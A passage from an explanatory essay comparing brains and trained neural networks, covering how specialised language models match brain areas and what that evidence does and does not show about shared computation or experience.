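For example, if the matching experts ranked 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, their average rank would be 3 and the displacement 0.5. One data set used five brain networks instead of six areas, so its chance rank was 3.

Displacement was positive in all 18 combinations of model, method and data set, and significant in 12. It reached 1.56 in the best case, where every matching expert ranked first or second, but was between 0.17 and 0.49 when pooled across all 62 people. The advantage was also tiny in absolute terms. The correlation between predicted and real activity was at most 0.0065 higher for the matching expert than for the others, and the difference was usually much smaller.

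The effect is small, but it seems to depend on the experts' subject. Sourati and colleagues also trained models on text in pirate English and other odd styles. This changed the models' activations more than the expert training did, but these models did not match the brain areas in the same way. In a stricter control, a list of words from each domain worked at least as well as the expert instruction on both sets of stories for one of the three models. Part of the effect may therefore come from making a topic more prominent, without changing how the model reasons about it.

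An instruction worked about as well as further training, though it leaves the weights unchanged. The differences between domains must therefore already exist in the original model, and the instruction brings out some of them. Specialising a model barely changed how well it predicted activity on average across the whole brain, so a study that reported only that average would have missed the effect.

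### Division of labour, computation and experience

These studies could support three different claims about brains and trained networks: that they divide functions among their parts in similar ways, that they perform the same computations, or that they have the same experiences.

The best-supported similarity between brains and trained networks is in how they divide labour. Several methods show a separation between language and reasoning in language models, and this is the clearest result of Han and colleagues. The evidence for a finer division between kinds of reasoning comes mainly from their study and is weakest for social reasoning. Even for language, the similarity is in which tasks share units, since the models have no counterpart to the language network's location in the brain.

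A brain and an artificial network can divide up tasks in the same way but carry them out differently. The language model that Lindsey and colleagues studied added 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. Its arithmetic units and a person's multiple-demand network could both be selective for sums even if people add in some other way.

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* reports that language models' activations can predict how the human language network responds to new sentences, but does not claim a one-to-one match. A regression can use any information the two systems share, even if they produce it in different ways, so successful prediction does not show that they are organised alike.

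Shared mistakes are more informative, because there are many ways to get a task wrong. People often see faces in objects such as sockets, and *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (Gupta and Dobs, 2025) found a similar tendency in networks trained to recognise both faces and objects. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* (Jacob, Pramod and colleagues, 2021) compared networks and people on more effects. Training on objects produced the Thatcher effect, in which a face with its eyes and mouth flipped looks grotesque when upright but almost normal upside down. But the trained networks did not process three-dimensional shape or partly hidden objects as people do. Vision networks therefore seem to share some of our computations but not others. There is much less evidence of this kind about reasoning in language models.

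*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* trained separate networks to reproduce the activity of individual visual areas. The network based on the fusiform face area identified faces better than those based on other areas, and better than a network trained on a visual task. The area's activity therefore reflects features that are useful for telling people apart, though the brain may extract them differently from the network.

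The studies measured accuracy, overlap between units and predictions of brain activity. A system could score the same on all of these whether or not it felt anything, so none of this evidence bears on experience. A similar division of labour would suggest similar experience only if there were reason to think that experience depends on how a system divides its work.
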